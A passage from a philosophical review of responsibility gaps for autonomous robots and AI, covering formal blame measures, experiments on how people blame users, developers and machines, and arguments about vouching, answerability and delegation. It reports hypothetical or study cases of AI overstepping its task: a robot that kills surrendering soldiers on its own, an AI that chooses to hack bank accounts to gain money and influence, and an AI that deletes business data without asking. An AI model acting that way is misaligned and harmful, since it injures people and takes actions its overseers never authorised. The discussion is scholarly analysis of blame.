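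Naumov and Tao prove that if everyone can see what has happened so far, a procedure has no gaps of this kind exactly when every possible course of events includes a moment at which one participant could guarantee either result. They call this an "elected dictatorship". Ruth never has this power, because she can guarantee only that the robot doesn't kill. The robot has it once it is running. If we model the robot as a participant, it is responsible for the killing under their definition, because it could have spared the soldiers. This closes the formal gap but doesn't solve the problem that concerns Champagne and Tonkens, that nobody can meaningfully blame a robot.

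In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025), Jiang and Naumov describe a collision involving Naumov's uncle. He braked at a yellow light, and a heavy lorry behind him couldn't have stopped in time. Under the formal definition, the uncle is responsible for the crash because driving on would have prevented it, and the lorry driver isn't because braking wouldn't have. Few people would assign blame this way, since the uncle was trying to obey the law and was the one who broke his neck.

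Jiang and Naumov also describe a gap that remains even when the agents act in turn. In many American states, a prisoner on death row escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the governor support clemency. If both refuse and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, neither could have saved him alone, whichever decided first. The case has the same structure as two switches, either of which starts the robot.

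The board and the governor may each be responsible because each refusal guaranteed the execution. Logicians call guaranteeing an outcome "seeing to it" that it happens. This explanation doesn't apply to Ruth and Omar, because pressing a switch guarantees that the robot runs but not that it kills. When both press, neither makes the killing certain or could have prevented it.

Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, use the definition as a principle for designing systems. A procedure has "k-oversight" if at least k participants are responsible for every harmful outcome. In their example, six factories discharge waste in turn, each choosing between two of three lakes. The fish in a lake die if four factories use it. If one AI agent chooses for the first three factories and another for the last three, each can keep all the fish alive whatever the other does,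 so both are responsible if any die. Mohsen and Naumov prove that if redistributing control can achieve k-oversight, it can do so with only k participants, and they give an efficient algorithm for finding such an arrangement.

For the robot, this supports requiring two keys rather than providing two switches. A year earlier, Jiang and Naumov had called it a defect, "diffusion", when several people are responsible, because each can blame the others. The two papers have different aims. Adding people with a veto makes harm less likely, but it also makes it harder to find one person to answer for the harm, and the blank check is meant to identify that person.

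### Putting the cause back in

In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Sander Beckers requires two things for moral responsibility: the agent's act must actually cause the outcome, and the agent's beliefs must meet a condition. To meet the causal requirement, the act must pass the NESS test, and there must be an alternative act that would not have produced the same causal path to the outcome.

An agent meets the belief condition if they either believed that another available act would make the outcome less likely, or believed that another available act would leave the outcome just as likely but would be less likely to cause it.

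Beckers adds the second part to handle firing squads. If ten expert marksmen all shoot and each is certain that the others will, no marksman makes the death more likely. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure therefore gives each marksman 0, so nobody is responsible. Beckers finds this unacceptable because each marksman could have avoided being a cause of the death at no risk to the victim, which is enough to make each responsible.

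The probability of the outcome still takes priority over the probability of being a cause of it. In another example, an assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that his partner will flip a switch that sets off a bomb. He flips a second switch, which makes the explosion certain. Because of the wiring, he has a 40% chance of being a cause of the explosion if he flips his switch and a 60% chance if he leaves it alone. Beckers says he is responsible anyway, because he knowingly raised the chance of an explosion from 60% to 100%.

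Beckers turns this into a degree of responsibility by adding the increase in the probability of the outcome to the increase in the probability of causing it, with an adjustable weight on the second. When Ruth is alone, pressing raises both probabilities by 0.02, so with a weight of 1 her degree of responsibility is 0.04. When Omar is waiting and is 90% likely to step in, the first increase drops to 0.002. The second stays at 0.02, because if she refused and Omar pressed, he would cause the killing and she wouldn't. Her total is then 0.022. Omar's presence therefore lowers Ruth's responsibility, but even if he were certain to press and the first increase fell to zero, the second would keep her total at 0.02.

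Causal models of this kind usually represent chance by assigning probabilities to unobserved background facts, such as whether this robot would bomb these soldiers if switched on. Someone who thinks the robot is truly free may deny that any such fact exists before the robot decides. This objection would not affect the probabilities, but it might undermine the claim that Ruth's press and the background facts together sufficed for the killing.

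Beckers's scores measure responsibility, which he regards as necessary but not sufficient for blame. He also excludes responsibility without causation, such as a captain's responsibility for whatever happens on the ship. None of these measures has a term for vouching. If Ruth signs a form vouching for the robot before pressing the switch, her score doesn't change unless the form affects the risk, the burden of refusing or whether the robot can start. Anyone who thinks that vouching in itself adds to her blame will need a separate argument for it.

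The table gives Ruth's result in five cases. In all of them, the risk is 2%, refusing has no downside, and Beckers's weight is 1. In the second and third cases, Ruth is certain that Omar will act. In the fourth, she thinks he is 90% likely to step in if she refuses, and in fact he would have.

| Case | But-for condition? | Chockler and Halpern: responsibility | Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner: blameworthiness | Naumov and Tao: blamable? | Beckers: responsibility |
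|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth alone; the robot kills | Yes | 1 | 0.02 | Yes | 0.04 |
| Two keys, both turned; the robot kills | Yes | 1 | 0.02 | Yes | 0.04 |
| Two switches, both pressed at once; the robot kills | No | 1/2 | 0 | Only together with Omar | 0.02 |
| Ruth presses, Omar waits; the robot kills | No | 1 or 1/2 | 0.002 | Only together with Omar | 0.022 |
| Ruth alone; the robot never kills | No killing | 0 | 0.02 | No | 0 |

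## Experiments on blame for causing and for enabling

Champagne and Tonkens's story about the mob relies on readers' reactions. Psychologists test such reactions by giving ordinary people descriptions of harms and asking whom they blame. In some of these experiments, one person makes a harm possible and another causes it. In more recent ones, a machine causes the harm.

### Two lists of possibilities

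Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird (2001), in *Naive causality*, argue that people understand "cause" and "allow" by thinking about which combinations of events are possible. (They mostly avoid "enable" because it suggests that somebody wanted the result.) If A will cause B, there are three possibilities:

- A happens and B happens.
- A doesn't happen and B happens anyway, for some other reason.
- Neither happens.

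If A will allow B, the possibilities are normally these:

- A happens and B happens.
- A happens and B doesn't.
- Neither happens.

"A causes B" rules out A without B, while "A allows B" rules out B without A. In both cases, B can't come before A. "Allow" also has a looser sense that rules out nothing, but someone who says that a short cut will allow you to avoid the traffic usually implies that you can't avoid it otherwise.

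If Omar is at home, Ruth's switch fits the second list, so on this theory she allows the killing but doesn't cause it. The robot's decision causes it, assuming the robot kills whenever it decides to and never otherwise.

"Modally instead of causally" could then mean blaming people for what they allow as well as for what they cause. But the phrase would be misleading, because on this theory "cause" and "allow" are equally modal. Both are about possibilities, and neither requires a push or a flow of energy. For instance, people say that smoking opium causes sleep without knowing how it works.

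In the theory, the difference between causing and allowing also depends on which possibilities people have in mind. Suppose a spark ignites vapor in a gasoline tank. If an explosion always requires both, the spark and the vapor play the same role. If a naked flame could also have ignited the vapor, the vapor allows the explosion and the spark causes it. Similarly, if Omar is ready at the second switch, the robot may kill even if Ruth doesn't press hers, so she allows the killing only in the looser sense.

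In one experiment, 20 Princeton students listed what was possible and impossible according to sentences like "Using the new fuel will allow the engine to survive the test". Nineteen usually listed some combinations as impossible, which is evidence against the view that causal words are only about probabilities. But the students tended to interpret "allow" more strictly than the theory predicted, so the experiment supports the distinction between the two lists less strongly.

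In a second experiment, another 20 students read descriptions that contained no causal words, such as one about flowers that a fertilizer helps only if they get sunlight. Told that a cause "brings about" an event and an enabling condition "makes the event possible", they correctly identified the cause and the enabling condition 85% of the time. So people can draw the distinction when asked, but this doesn't show that they use it when they blame someone.

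### The open elevator shaft

In *It's Not My Fault, Your Honor, I'm Only the Enabler*, Frosch, Johnson-Laird and Cowley (2007) reported two experiments on whether people hold causers more responsible than enablers. An extended version, *Causes, enablers, and the law*, reports three experiments, with 34, 20 and 32 students at British universities.

Each of their six stories has an enabler and a causer. In one, a contractor leaves an elevator shaft open and unguarded. Another man, who knows this, invites David to step inside, and David is badly injured. In another, a manufacturer oversupplies guns to shops in states with weak gun laws, and a man buys one and commits murder. The students used five-point scales to rate how responsible a person was, how long that person's prison sentence should be (from nothing to life) and how much that person should pay in damages (from nothing to £100,000).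 A fourth scale ran from "enable" to "cause".

Participants rated causers higher than enablers on every scale in all three experiments. In the first experiment, one group rated causers and another rated enablers, and their answers hardly overlapped. If the groups were the same size, then in about 96% of possible pairings of a student from each group, the student rating a causer gave the higher responsibility score, counting ties as half.

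The harm depended on the enabler in these stories too, so the results seem to count against the modal analysis. But most of the causers did something deliberate and vicious, while the enablers were mostly careless, so the students may have been responding to malice more than to causation.

One story didn't have this contrast. Max lends Mary his car, knowing that the brakes are faulty. She drives a little recklessly, the brakes fail and another driver gets hurt. In the first experiment, the students didn't consistently rate Mary as more of a cause than Max. Frosch and colleagues then rewrote the story so that Max tells Mary about the brakes, and the expected difference appeared in the later experiments. The crash depended on Max lending the car in both versions, but in the second he had warned Mary and she knew about the danger.

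Elizabeth Gilbert describes an experiment with a similar story about a man called Josh. People rated Josh as more of a cause of his friend's accident if he had known about the bad brakes. If he had also warned her, the rating fell almost to its level when he knew nothing. An activator resembles Max in the version where he says nothing, because the activator knows about the danger and may have nobody she can usefully warn.

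### Where blame stops

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, set out the order in which people normally consider such facts. People notice that an event has violated a norm, then ask whether a person or group caused it. If nobody did, they may feel angry or sad, but they don't blame anyone. If somebody did, they ask whether that agent caused it intentionally. They consider the agent's reasons if it was intentional. If it wasn't, they ask whether the agent should have prevented the event and could have done so, which includes being able to foresee it.

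Malle and colleagues' theory requires a causal link before any blame, but they think even a modest causal contribution is enough to make people go on to ask about intention. They also treat letting someone die as involving an agent, although it needn't involve physical movement. Switching on a robot that then kills would very probably count. But they don't say what causation is, so a defender of the modal analysis could suggest that people at this stage are only checking whether the event depended on someone.

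The but-for claim also bears on whether Ruth could have prevented the killing. She could have, by leaving the robot off. But according to the theory, people will blame her for an unintended killing only if they think she should have prevented it. Vouching might affect that judgment, because it could lead people to expect more of her. Malle and colleagues cite evidence from 1986 that people in higher positions have stronger obligations to prevent harm and get more blame when it occurs.

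Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested parts of the theory on 199 Americans acting as mock jurors in cases of unintentional harm involving AI. They compared pairs of parties that a juror regarded as causes of the same harm. When one party met more of the theory's other conditions (an obligation and a capacity to prevent the harm), it received at least as much fault as the other in 84% of comparisons, against 58% if the shares were randomly shuffled. When both met the same conditions, their shares were within ten percentage points of each other only 37% of the time. The theory therefore seems better at predicting which party gets more blame than how much each party gets.

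### A user who asks for money

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, measured blame and dependence separately. In their stories, a person uses an AI system that ends up hacking bank accounts. British and American participants rated the blame of the user and the AI from 0 to 100, and estimated how likely the losses would have been without each one. A low estimate means the participant thought the losses depended heavily on that party.

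In one of the five studies, just over 50 people read each of three versions. In the first, the user told the AI to make money by hacking. In the second, the user asked only for money, and the AI chose to hack. In the third, the AI decided by itself to acquire money to gain influence.

| Version | Blame: user | Blame: AI | Likelihood of losses without user | Likelihood of losses without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
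| User chose the goal and the method | 86.7 | 47.4 | 24.0 | 21.8 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the method | 49.7 | 73.7 | 41.0 | 19.0 |
| AI chose both | 49.4 | 73.2 | 48.3 | 29.1 |

When the user chose both the goal and the method, people thought that the losses depended about equally on the user and the AI, yet they blamed the user nearly twice as much. The result was similar when the AI told a human to hack the accounts and the human obeyed. People rated the human's blame at 86.5 and the AI's at 57.2, again with no significant difference in how much they thought the losses depended on each. These results are good evidence that the ordinary concept of blame isn't the plain modal one.

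Dependence isn't necessary for people to hold someone responsible either. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2013) report that people sometimes hold a member of a group responsible even though that person's contribution made no difference, and that these judgments are affected by whether the contribution would have made a difference in other situations. This suggests that many people would still hold Ruth responsible if Omar were standing by.

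The scores of about 49 for users who didn't choose the hacking don't clearly support Champagne and Tonkens's "quite a bit of blame", because people disagreed widely. When 50 people read the version in which the AI chose only the method, the user's average score was 45 with a standard deviation of 35, so many answers must have been far from the average. These users also hadn't vouched for anything, and the stories didn't say that they knew the AI might commit a crime. An experiment on the modal analysis would have to vary vouching, knowledge and pressing the switch separately.

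Blame for the user also depended on who else was in the story. It fell from 49.7 to 28.2 when Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, even though the user's request was the same. It also fell when they added a developer who had skipped the safety tests. These participants seem to have spread the blame among whoever the story mentioned, whereas Champagne and Tonkens single out the person who completed the list of conditions. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, likewise found that blaming one agent more reduced blame for the other, whether the agents were humans or machines. Their participants blamed agents who violated norms more than those who didn't, which fits an account based on fault.

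Having a choice also affects how responsible people feel. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI system offered them one, two, four or six possible actions, and they could always reject all of them. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. People offered only one action felt less responsible than those offered more, but whether they were offered two, four or six made no significant difference.

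Supervisors with a choice of actions felt more responsible for that last crash, even though no action could have saved the drone. They may not have realized this, since some of the actions looked plausible. Ruth has only one button, but unlike these supervisors she can prevent the harm by refusing to press it.

### General Smith's two pilots

In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2023) based an experiment on Sparrow's case of the surrendering soldiers, with 307 participants in the United States, Japan and Germany. General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but its pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. The pilot was an experienced human in half of the versions and an AI that makes its own decisions in the other half. Each participant read one version and rated the moral responsibility of the pilot and the general on a seven-point scale.

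People held Smith more responsible when the pilot was an AI, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. They held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, but on average still rated it above the midpoint of the scale. The average rating for the general and the pilot together was about the same in both versions.

Smith gave the same order in both versions, and the bombing depended on it in both, so something other than dependence must explain why his rating rose. Perhaps people shift blame to the general when the pilot is a less suitable target. That would fit Champagne and Tonkens's view that it matters whether the robot can suffer. Or people may have blamed Smith for a fault, because they thought it reckless to send a machine that makes its own decisions. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations.

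Even if the first explanation is right, it would show only that many people's concept of blame works this way, not that Smith deserves more blame. The same participants held the AI morally responsible, which Kneer and Christen regard as a mistake. Anyone who cites the general's rating as evidence of what he deserves has to accept the AI's rating too, or explain why people's judgments are reliable for generals but not for machines.

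### Taking the machine off the list

According to Nguyen and colleagues, earlier experiments by Gabriel Lima and colleagues found that people hold both developers and users responsible for harm by machines but expect developers to pay more. Nguyen and colleagues studied what happens to the blame people place on the machine when the law doesn't allow the machine to be blamed. In each of two cases, every mock juror divided 100% of the legal fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI.

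About 36% of the jurors gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. One juror gave an AI 65% of the fault for deleting business data without checking with anyone, and saw no separate blame for the company because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". The experimenters then told the jurors that an AI isn't a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without the AI.

Three jurors gave the same first answer in a case about a leaked manuscript: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One then moved the AI's whole share to the company. Another divided it among the other three roughly in proportion to their existing shares. The third gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%.

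In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, at least some of its share went to the user or the victim. This is partly because the remaining shares have to grow if they still add up to 100. But in 26 of the 95 answers where a proportional division was possible, the user or the victim got clearly more than that division would have given them.

Since the jurors couldn't leave any fault unassigned, their answers don't show whether they believe in responsibility gaps. But the third juror raised the victim's share from 10% to 25% without learning anything new about what the victim had done, so the two answers can't both be right about what the victim deserved.

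## A careful commander whose robot kills: can necessity stand in for fault?

Suppose Ruth is now a commander, and two hundred civilians are trapped in a town that no human convoy can reach. An autonomous robot could lead them out, and no simpler machine could. Ruth spends months testing it, asks outsiders to look for problems and gives it only the weapons the journey requires. She publicly vouches for it and switches it on, which nobody else would have done. The robot brings the civilians to safety, but on the way, for reasons of its own, it kills twenty soldiers who are trying to surrender.

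The killing depended on Ruth's choice, and she knew that something like it was possible. But she took every precaution and had a very good reason to act. If she is to blame for the deaths, it must be because they depended on her choice or because she vouched for the robot.

### The lorry driver

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The child would have lived if the driver had stayed at home, and the driver knew, as every driver does, that driving a lorry can kill someone. The argument for the modal analysis requires that this kind of dependence and foresight be enough for blame. If they were, the driver would be to blame for the death, but hardly anyone thinks he is.

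The lorry case is harder for Champagne and Tonkens than the case of the babysitter who kills a child. They could say that the parent escapes blame for the murder because the babysitter can be punished. But a lorry can't suffer any more than a robot can, so nobody can be punished in the driver's place. They could reply that a lorry doesn't decide anything, whereas the robot did something that would be a war crime if a human did it. That explains why the soldiers' relatives would be so eager to find a culprit, but it doesn't make Ruth any less careful than the driver.

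Williams used the case to illustrate "agent-regret", the special sorrow of people who wish that their own actions hadn't contributed to something terrible. Most people would find it disturbing if the driver felt no worse than a passerby. A defender of the modal analysis might say he should feel worse because the death depended on him. But suppose a tourist had stopped him a minute earlier to ask for directions, so that he reached the crossing just as the child ran out. The death would then depend on her question as much as on his driving. She might feel awful, but few people would expect her to visit the parents. Something more than necessity must set the driver apart, presumably that he was driving the lorry and it was his job to watch for children.

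### Either no fault or no need to vouch

Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, compares the commander who vouches for a robot to the lorry driver and poses a dilemma for the blank check. If the commander wasn't at fault, blaming her is inappropriate whatever she agreed to. If she was at fault, people can already blame her for that, so her agreement is redundant. Nobody can make it fitting for others to hate them just by declaring that they deserve it, and Kiener thinks the same is true of blame.

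The dilemma assumes that blame requires fault. Kiener supports this by considering the main theories of blame. Some philosophers think blame is a negative moral judgment, which must be about something the person did wrong. Others think it is an emotion such as resentment, which doesn't fit someone who did nothing wrong. On T. M. Scanlon's theory, blaming someone means changing your relationship with them, for instance by no longer considering them a friend, and you would have no reason to do that without a fault. Kiener argues that if blame didn't require fault, we couldn't distinguish it from sadness or disappointment. He adds that criminal punishment requires fault too, because it communicates blame.

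Kiener's idea of fault is broad. It may even cover acts that come from a flawed character the person couldn't control, so people who believe in blame without control can accept his argument. To refute it, a critic would need a case where someone deserves blame even though neither their conduct nor their character was faulty. The lorry driver is the obvious candidate, but people tend to stop blaming him when they learn how carefully he was driving.

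The other half of the dilemma is less secure, because vouching can create a fault. Champagne and Tonkens point out that a person who vouches for a robot tells the world that she thinks it will have good judgment. If Ruth had vouched for the robot without testing it, she would have misled everyone who relied on her word, while silently pressing the switch would not have misled them. But she did test it, and her estimate was reasonable.

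Champagne and Tonkens also say that the person who vouches has "promised a happy outcome", but one of their own examples suggests that breaking this promise doesn't put Ruth at fault. Parents sometimes vouch for a grown child's mortgage. If the child loses their job and stops paying, the parents owe the bank money, and they do wrong if they can pay and refuse, but they aren't to blame for the default. Similarly, Ruth may owe the soldiers' relatives a great deal because she vouched, and may deserve blame if she refuses to give it, without being to blame for the deaths.

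### Agreeing to punishment in advance

The law sometimes punishes people without proof of fault, under rules of "strict liability". Kiener asks whether the blank check could work as a strict liability rule and finds the case for it weak. Strict liability offenses are usually minor and carry little stigma, unlike the killing of prisoners. Strict liability also normally falls on whoever benefits most from a dangerous activity. Commanders use robots to protect their soldiers and serve their country, and Kiener doubts that the prestige of the job makes them the main beneficiaries.

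Ruth did agree to be liable, which partly answers the complaint that strict liability heavily burdens people who have no control over it. Kiener thinks this gives her too little control. She can't foresee what she will be liable for, and if accepting liability is a condition of her job, her only chance to refuse it is to turn the job down. Letting commanders decide case by case would be fairer, but the responsibility gap would then close only when a commander agreed to be liable. Kiener's second dilemma is this trade-off between commanders' freedom to refuse liability and the certainty that someone will be liable.

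The dilemma is a serious problem for the original proposal, which made liability part of holding high office. The 2023 version handles it better because no robot may run until somebody has vouched for it. If people obey this rule, Ruth can be free to refuse without any risk of leaving victims with nobody to hold liable, because the robot will stay off unless somebody else volunteers.

It matters here that vouching is necessary, because this guarantees that somebody has accepted liability. It doesn't show that she deserves blame. Her freedom to refuse is also limited, since refusing would leave two hundred people in the town.

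### "The only kind of fault available"

Champagne and Tonkens answer the first dilemma. They think an indirect fault is enough if the person has consented to it, especially when it is "the only kind of fault available", whereas the usual view requires a direct fault.

An indirect fault could be a fault in an earlier decision, such as a drunk driver's decision to drink before driving. This is ordinary fault, and the driver is at fault whether or not he agreed beforehand to take the blame. Likewise, if Ruth had been careless in deciding to use the robot, she would be at fault whether or not she had vouched.

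Alternatively, an indirect fault could be one that exists only because the person accepted it. Kiener denies that a declaration can create such a fault, and the lack of any other fault doesn't make it more plausible that it can. If investigators find that nobody was careless before a plane crash, an airline employee who volunteers to take the blame is still not at fault.

The other reply is that the activator knew about the danger. Champagne and Tonkens think this knowledge exposes her to charges such as negligence. They compare her to someone with access to a nuclear briefcase, who ought to understand what might follow from using it. They also quote the philosopher Susan Wolf's phrase "equal recklessness deserves equal blame".

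But Ruth wasn't reckless, because a reckless person knowingly takes an unjustified risk, and hers was justified. The lorry driver also takes a known risk every morning. Knowing that an act could cause harm gives a person reason to ask whether the risk is worth taking, and Ruth asked this and answered it well.

Champagne and Tonkens might say that switching on a truly autonomous robot is always, or nearly always, reckless. They suggest that less autonomous robots might offer most or all of the practical benefits while keeping a traceable connection to human decisions. This would often be a strong criticism of an activator. But if a simpler machine could have rescued the civilians, Ruth would be to blame because she was at fault for taking a needless risk.

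A commander who sends out an untested robot to impress a visiting minister is reckless even if it comes back without hurting anyone, and even if a colleague would have sent it in his place. So his fault doesn't depend on any claim about what would have happened without him. If the robot does kill, such a claim might help explain why he is to blame for the deaths as well as for the risk. It would do so by connecting his fault to the outcome, as causation usually does, but Ruth has no fault to connect.

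Wolf's phrase is also hard to reconcile with Champagne and Tonkens's view that no one can be blamed until harm occurs, because the commander who wanted to impress the minister is equally reckless whether or not his robot kills anyone.

### Owing the relatives an answer

Ruth may still owe the soldiers' relatives something. Kiener thinks people like her can make themselves answerable, before or after the harm, just by saying so. They then have to explain what happened, and may also have to apologize or take steps to stop it happening again.

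Kiener bases this on the philosopher David Owens's account of promises, which holds that promises bind because people have an interest in controlling what others are obliged to do. Kiener thinks victims have a similar interest. They want somebody to *owe* them an explanation, and they want to be the ones who can waive it. Otherwise their loss looks like a natural misfortune, or a matter for an insurance company. But wanting someone to have an obligation isn't enough to create one. Your neighbor can't oblige you to paint his house just by wanting you to be obliged. So somebody has to take on the obligation, and Kiener thinks that person may have a duty to do so in severe cases, where nobody else meaningfully can.

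Only people involved in developing or using the machine can make themselves answerable in this way. Kiener measures involvement by how close a person's conduct was to the harm and how important their contribution was. He requires involvement because outsiders can't explain what happened, and their apologies might insult victims. An engineer was involved even if a colleague would have done the same work just as well, so this isn't a but-for test.

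Two years later, Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, went further and argued that careful people can be answerable even if they never volunteer. It is enough that they caused or contributed to a harm and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. The lorry driver meets both conditions, but the tourist who asked him for directions doesn't, because she had no particular obligation to prevent road accidents.

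Kiener's argument starts from the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason doesn't disappear when you fail to act on it. If you should have taken your children to the beach today and didn't, you now have a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologize. The driver did everything he reasonably could to avoid hitting anyone but hit a child anyway. The next best thing he can do is answer to the parents. His answer can be short, and he owes it to them even if they already know he was careful. If he shrugged off the death as bad luck, they could rightly blame him for that. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof.

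On this view, Ruth is answerable for the killing if switching the robot on contributed to causing it. Kiener says that several conditions jointly cause an outcome when each was necessary for it and together they were sufficient. Ruth's act, the robot's decision and the other necessary conditions seem to fit this description. So the but-for claim is relevant here because it helps to show that she contributed.

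A person can be answerable for a harm that didn't depend on what they did, though. In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer's software and a user's settings are each enough to make a car crash. Neither was necessary for the crash, but both people are answerable. In another, the engineer's backup system would have caused the crash if the user's settings hadn't, and only the user is answerable. By the same reasoning, if Omar had been waiting at a second switch as a backup, Ruth would be answerable for the killing and he would not. Answerability therefore requires causing the harm, and doing something necessary for it is only one way of causing it.

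Engineers, testers, regulators and users all have obligations to guard against harm, and many of them may have contributed to it. Kiener concludes that the problem is too much responsibility instead of too little. Making everyone answer is impractical, and picking a few people arbitrarily would be unfair. But if someone volunteers to answer, others can fairly turn to her. This may be the best argument for vouching. Vouching doesn't make Ruth guilty, but it gives the relatives a fair reason to go to her first.

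Both sides of this debate have recently emphasized answerability too, Champagne in 2025 and Kiener, with coauthors, in 2026. Kiener doubts that anyone would still need blame under a fair system of answerability, unless an inquiry found somebody at fault. This may not satisfy relatives who want to see someone punished, but their wish isn't evidence that Ruth deserves punishment.

David Enoch, in *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency*, also starts from Williams's case, but argues that the lorry driver becomes responsible only by an act of will, which he ought to perform. People can take responsibility in this way only for things in the "penumbra" of their agency, which includes the unforeseen consequences of their own acts and what their child or country does, but not the movements of the planets.

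Enoch's view doesn't require a causal or a modal link. A citizen could take responsibility for a war that her country would have fought without her and that she did nothing to bring about. Ruth is an easier case, because the killing was an unforeseen consequence of something she did, and would have been even if Omar had been ready to press the switch. If she later refused to have anything to do with the relatives, Enoch could say that she was failing in her duty to take responsibility. She would then be at fault, even though she had done nothing wrong before the killing.

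### Responsibility by delegation

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, describes Jacinta, whose self-driving car is taking her to the supermarket when a child runs into the road. The car's sensors are slow to detect the child because of the patchy sunlight. The car asks Jacinta to take over, but she has too little time, and it hits and injures the child even though nobody was obviously negligent.

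In Porter's view, Jacinta is responsible because she delegated the driving to the car, which drove in her place and with her authority. The injury is therefore attributable to her as if she had been driving. Merely starting the trip would not make her responsible, just as someone who sets up a cricket match isn't responsible if the ball knocks out a fielder. The injury is also attributable to the engineers who set the limits of the car's behavior and the regulators who approved it. For Porter, this means that they are all open to moral appraisal, but not necessarily to blame.

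They escape blame only if they were not negligent, they considered values such as whether the risk was fairly distributed, and their purpose justified the risk. Jacinta might fail the last condition if she used the car only for convenience and because she enjoyed the technology. Ruth meets all three. Porter writes that "gaps in blame do not entail gaps in responsibility," and on this view the killing is attributable to Ruth even though she isn't to blame for it.

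This standard is stricter than negligence, but it is still a standard of fault, because it makes people blameworthy for imposing a risk without a good enough reason. Delegation links a person to the harm. Ruth delegated the mission to the robot whether or not Omar would have done so in her place, so the link isn't modal. Porter also doesn't require the person who delegates to have physically caused the harm.

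However, Porter's view may not extend to a robot with something close to free will. The machines Porter has in mind take over decision-making tasks without really making decisions as a human does. Authority also usually has limits. If you authorize an agent to sell your house and he robs the buyer, he isn't acting in your name. Jacinta's car was still doing the driving she had delegated to it when it hit the child, but Ruth sent her robot to rescue civilians, and killing prisoners wasn't part of that task.

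### Gambling with other people's lives

Taddeo and Blanchard made the proposal closest to the blank check. In 2022 they argued that people who design, develop or deploy autonomous weapons can close the responsibility gap by taking a "moral gambit", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does, knowing that they can't predict all of it. Taddeo and Blanchard insist that each person must choose this freely, with full information. They object that blaming people for their rank, as in the original blank check, makes them responsible only in name. The gambit doesn't replace their causal condition on blame, which Champagne and Tonkens wanted to weaken.

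They allow the gambit only for weapons that aren't meant to kill, because with a lethal weapon a commander would be gambling with other people's lives. On this view, Ruth was wrong to send out a lethal robot, and people could blame her for that whether or not she had vouched for it. If her robot had carried only nonlethal weapons and killed the soldiers anyway, she would have taken a permissible gamble and lost. Kiener's first dilemma would apply again, because she would be taking the blame for something she did without fault.

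Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind?*, doubts that armies would hold people to responsibility they had accepted in advance for a weapon. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including an aid worker and seven children. The Pentagon admitted that the strike was a tragic mistake but punished nobody. Chomanski cites a 2014 Amnesty International report, which found that American commanders decide whether cases go to trial, even though their own judgment may be in question. In such a system, somebody who had accepted responsibility could still escape any consequences when the weapon killed people.

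If an army did enforce the rule, Chomanski expects the opposite problem. In the early 1980s, a team at the US Food and Drug Administration was ready to recommend approving a new kind of insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. A supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. A commander has a similar incentive not to use her robot if people will blame her for what it does but not for deaths it could have prevented. Ruth might protect herself by leaving the civilians in the town.

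Chomanski suggests that the blank check raises similar worries. Champagne and Tonkens consider the danger of too much caution and reply that armies could still use less autonomous robots. This doesn't help the civilians in the town, because no simpler machine could have reached them. Blaming commanders only when they are at fault would reduce the danger of too much caution. Ruth would know that if the mission went wrong she would have to face the relatives and explain her decision, but nobody would condemn her if she had been careful and had a good enough reason.
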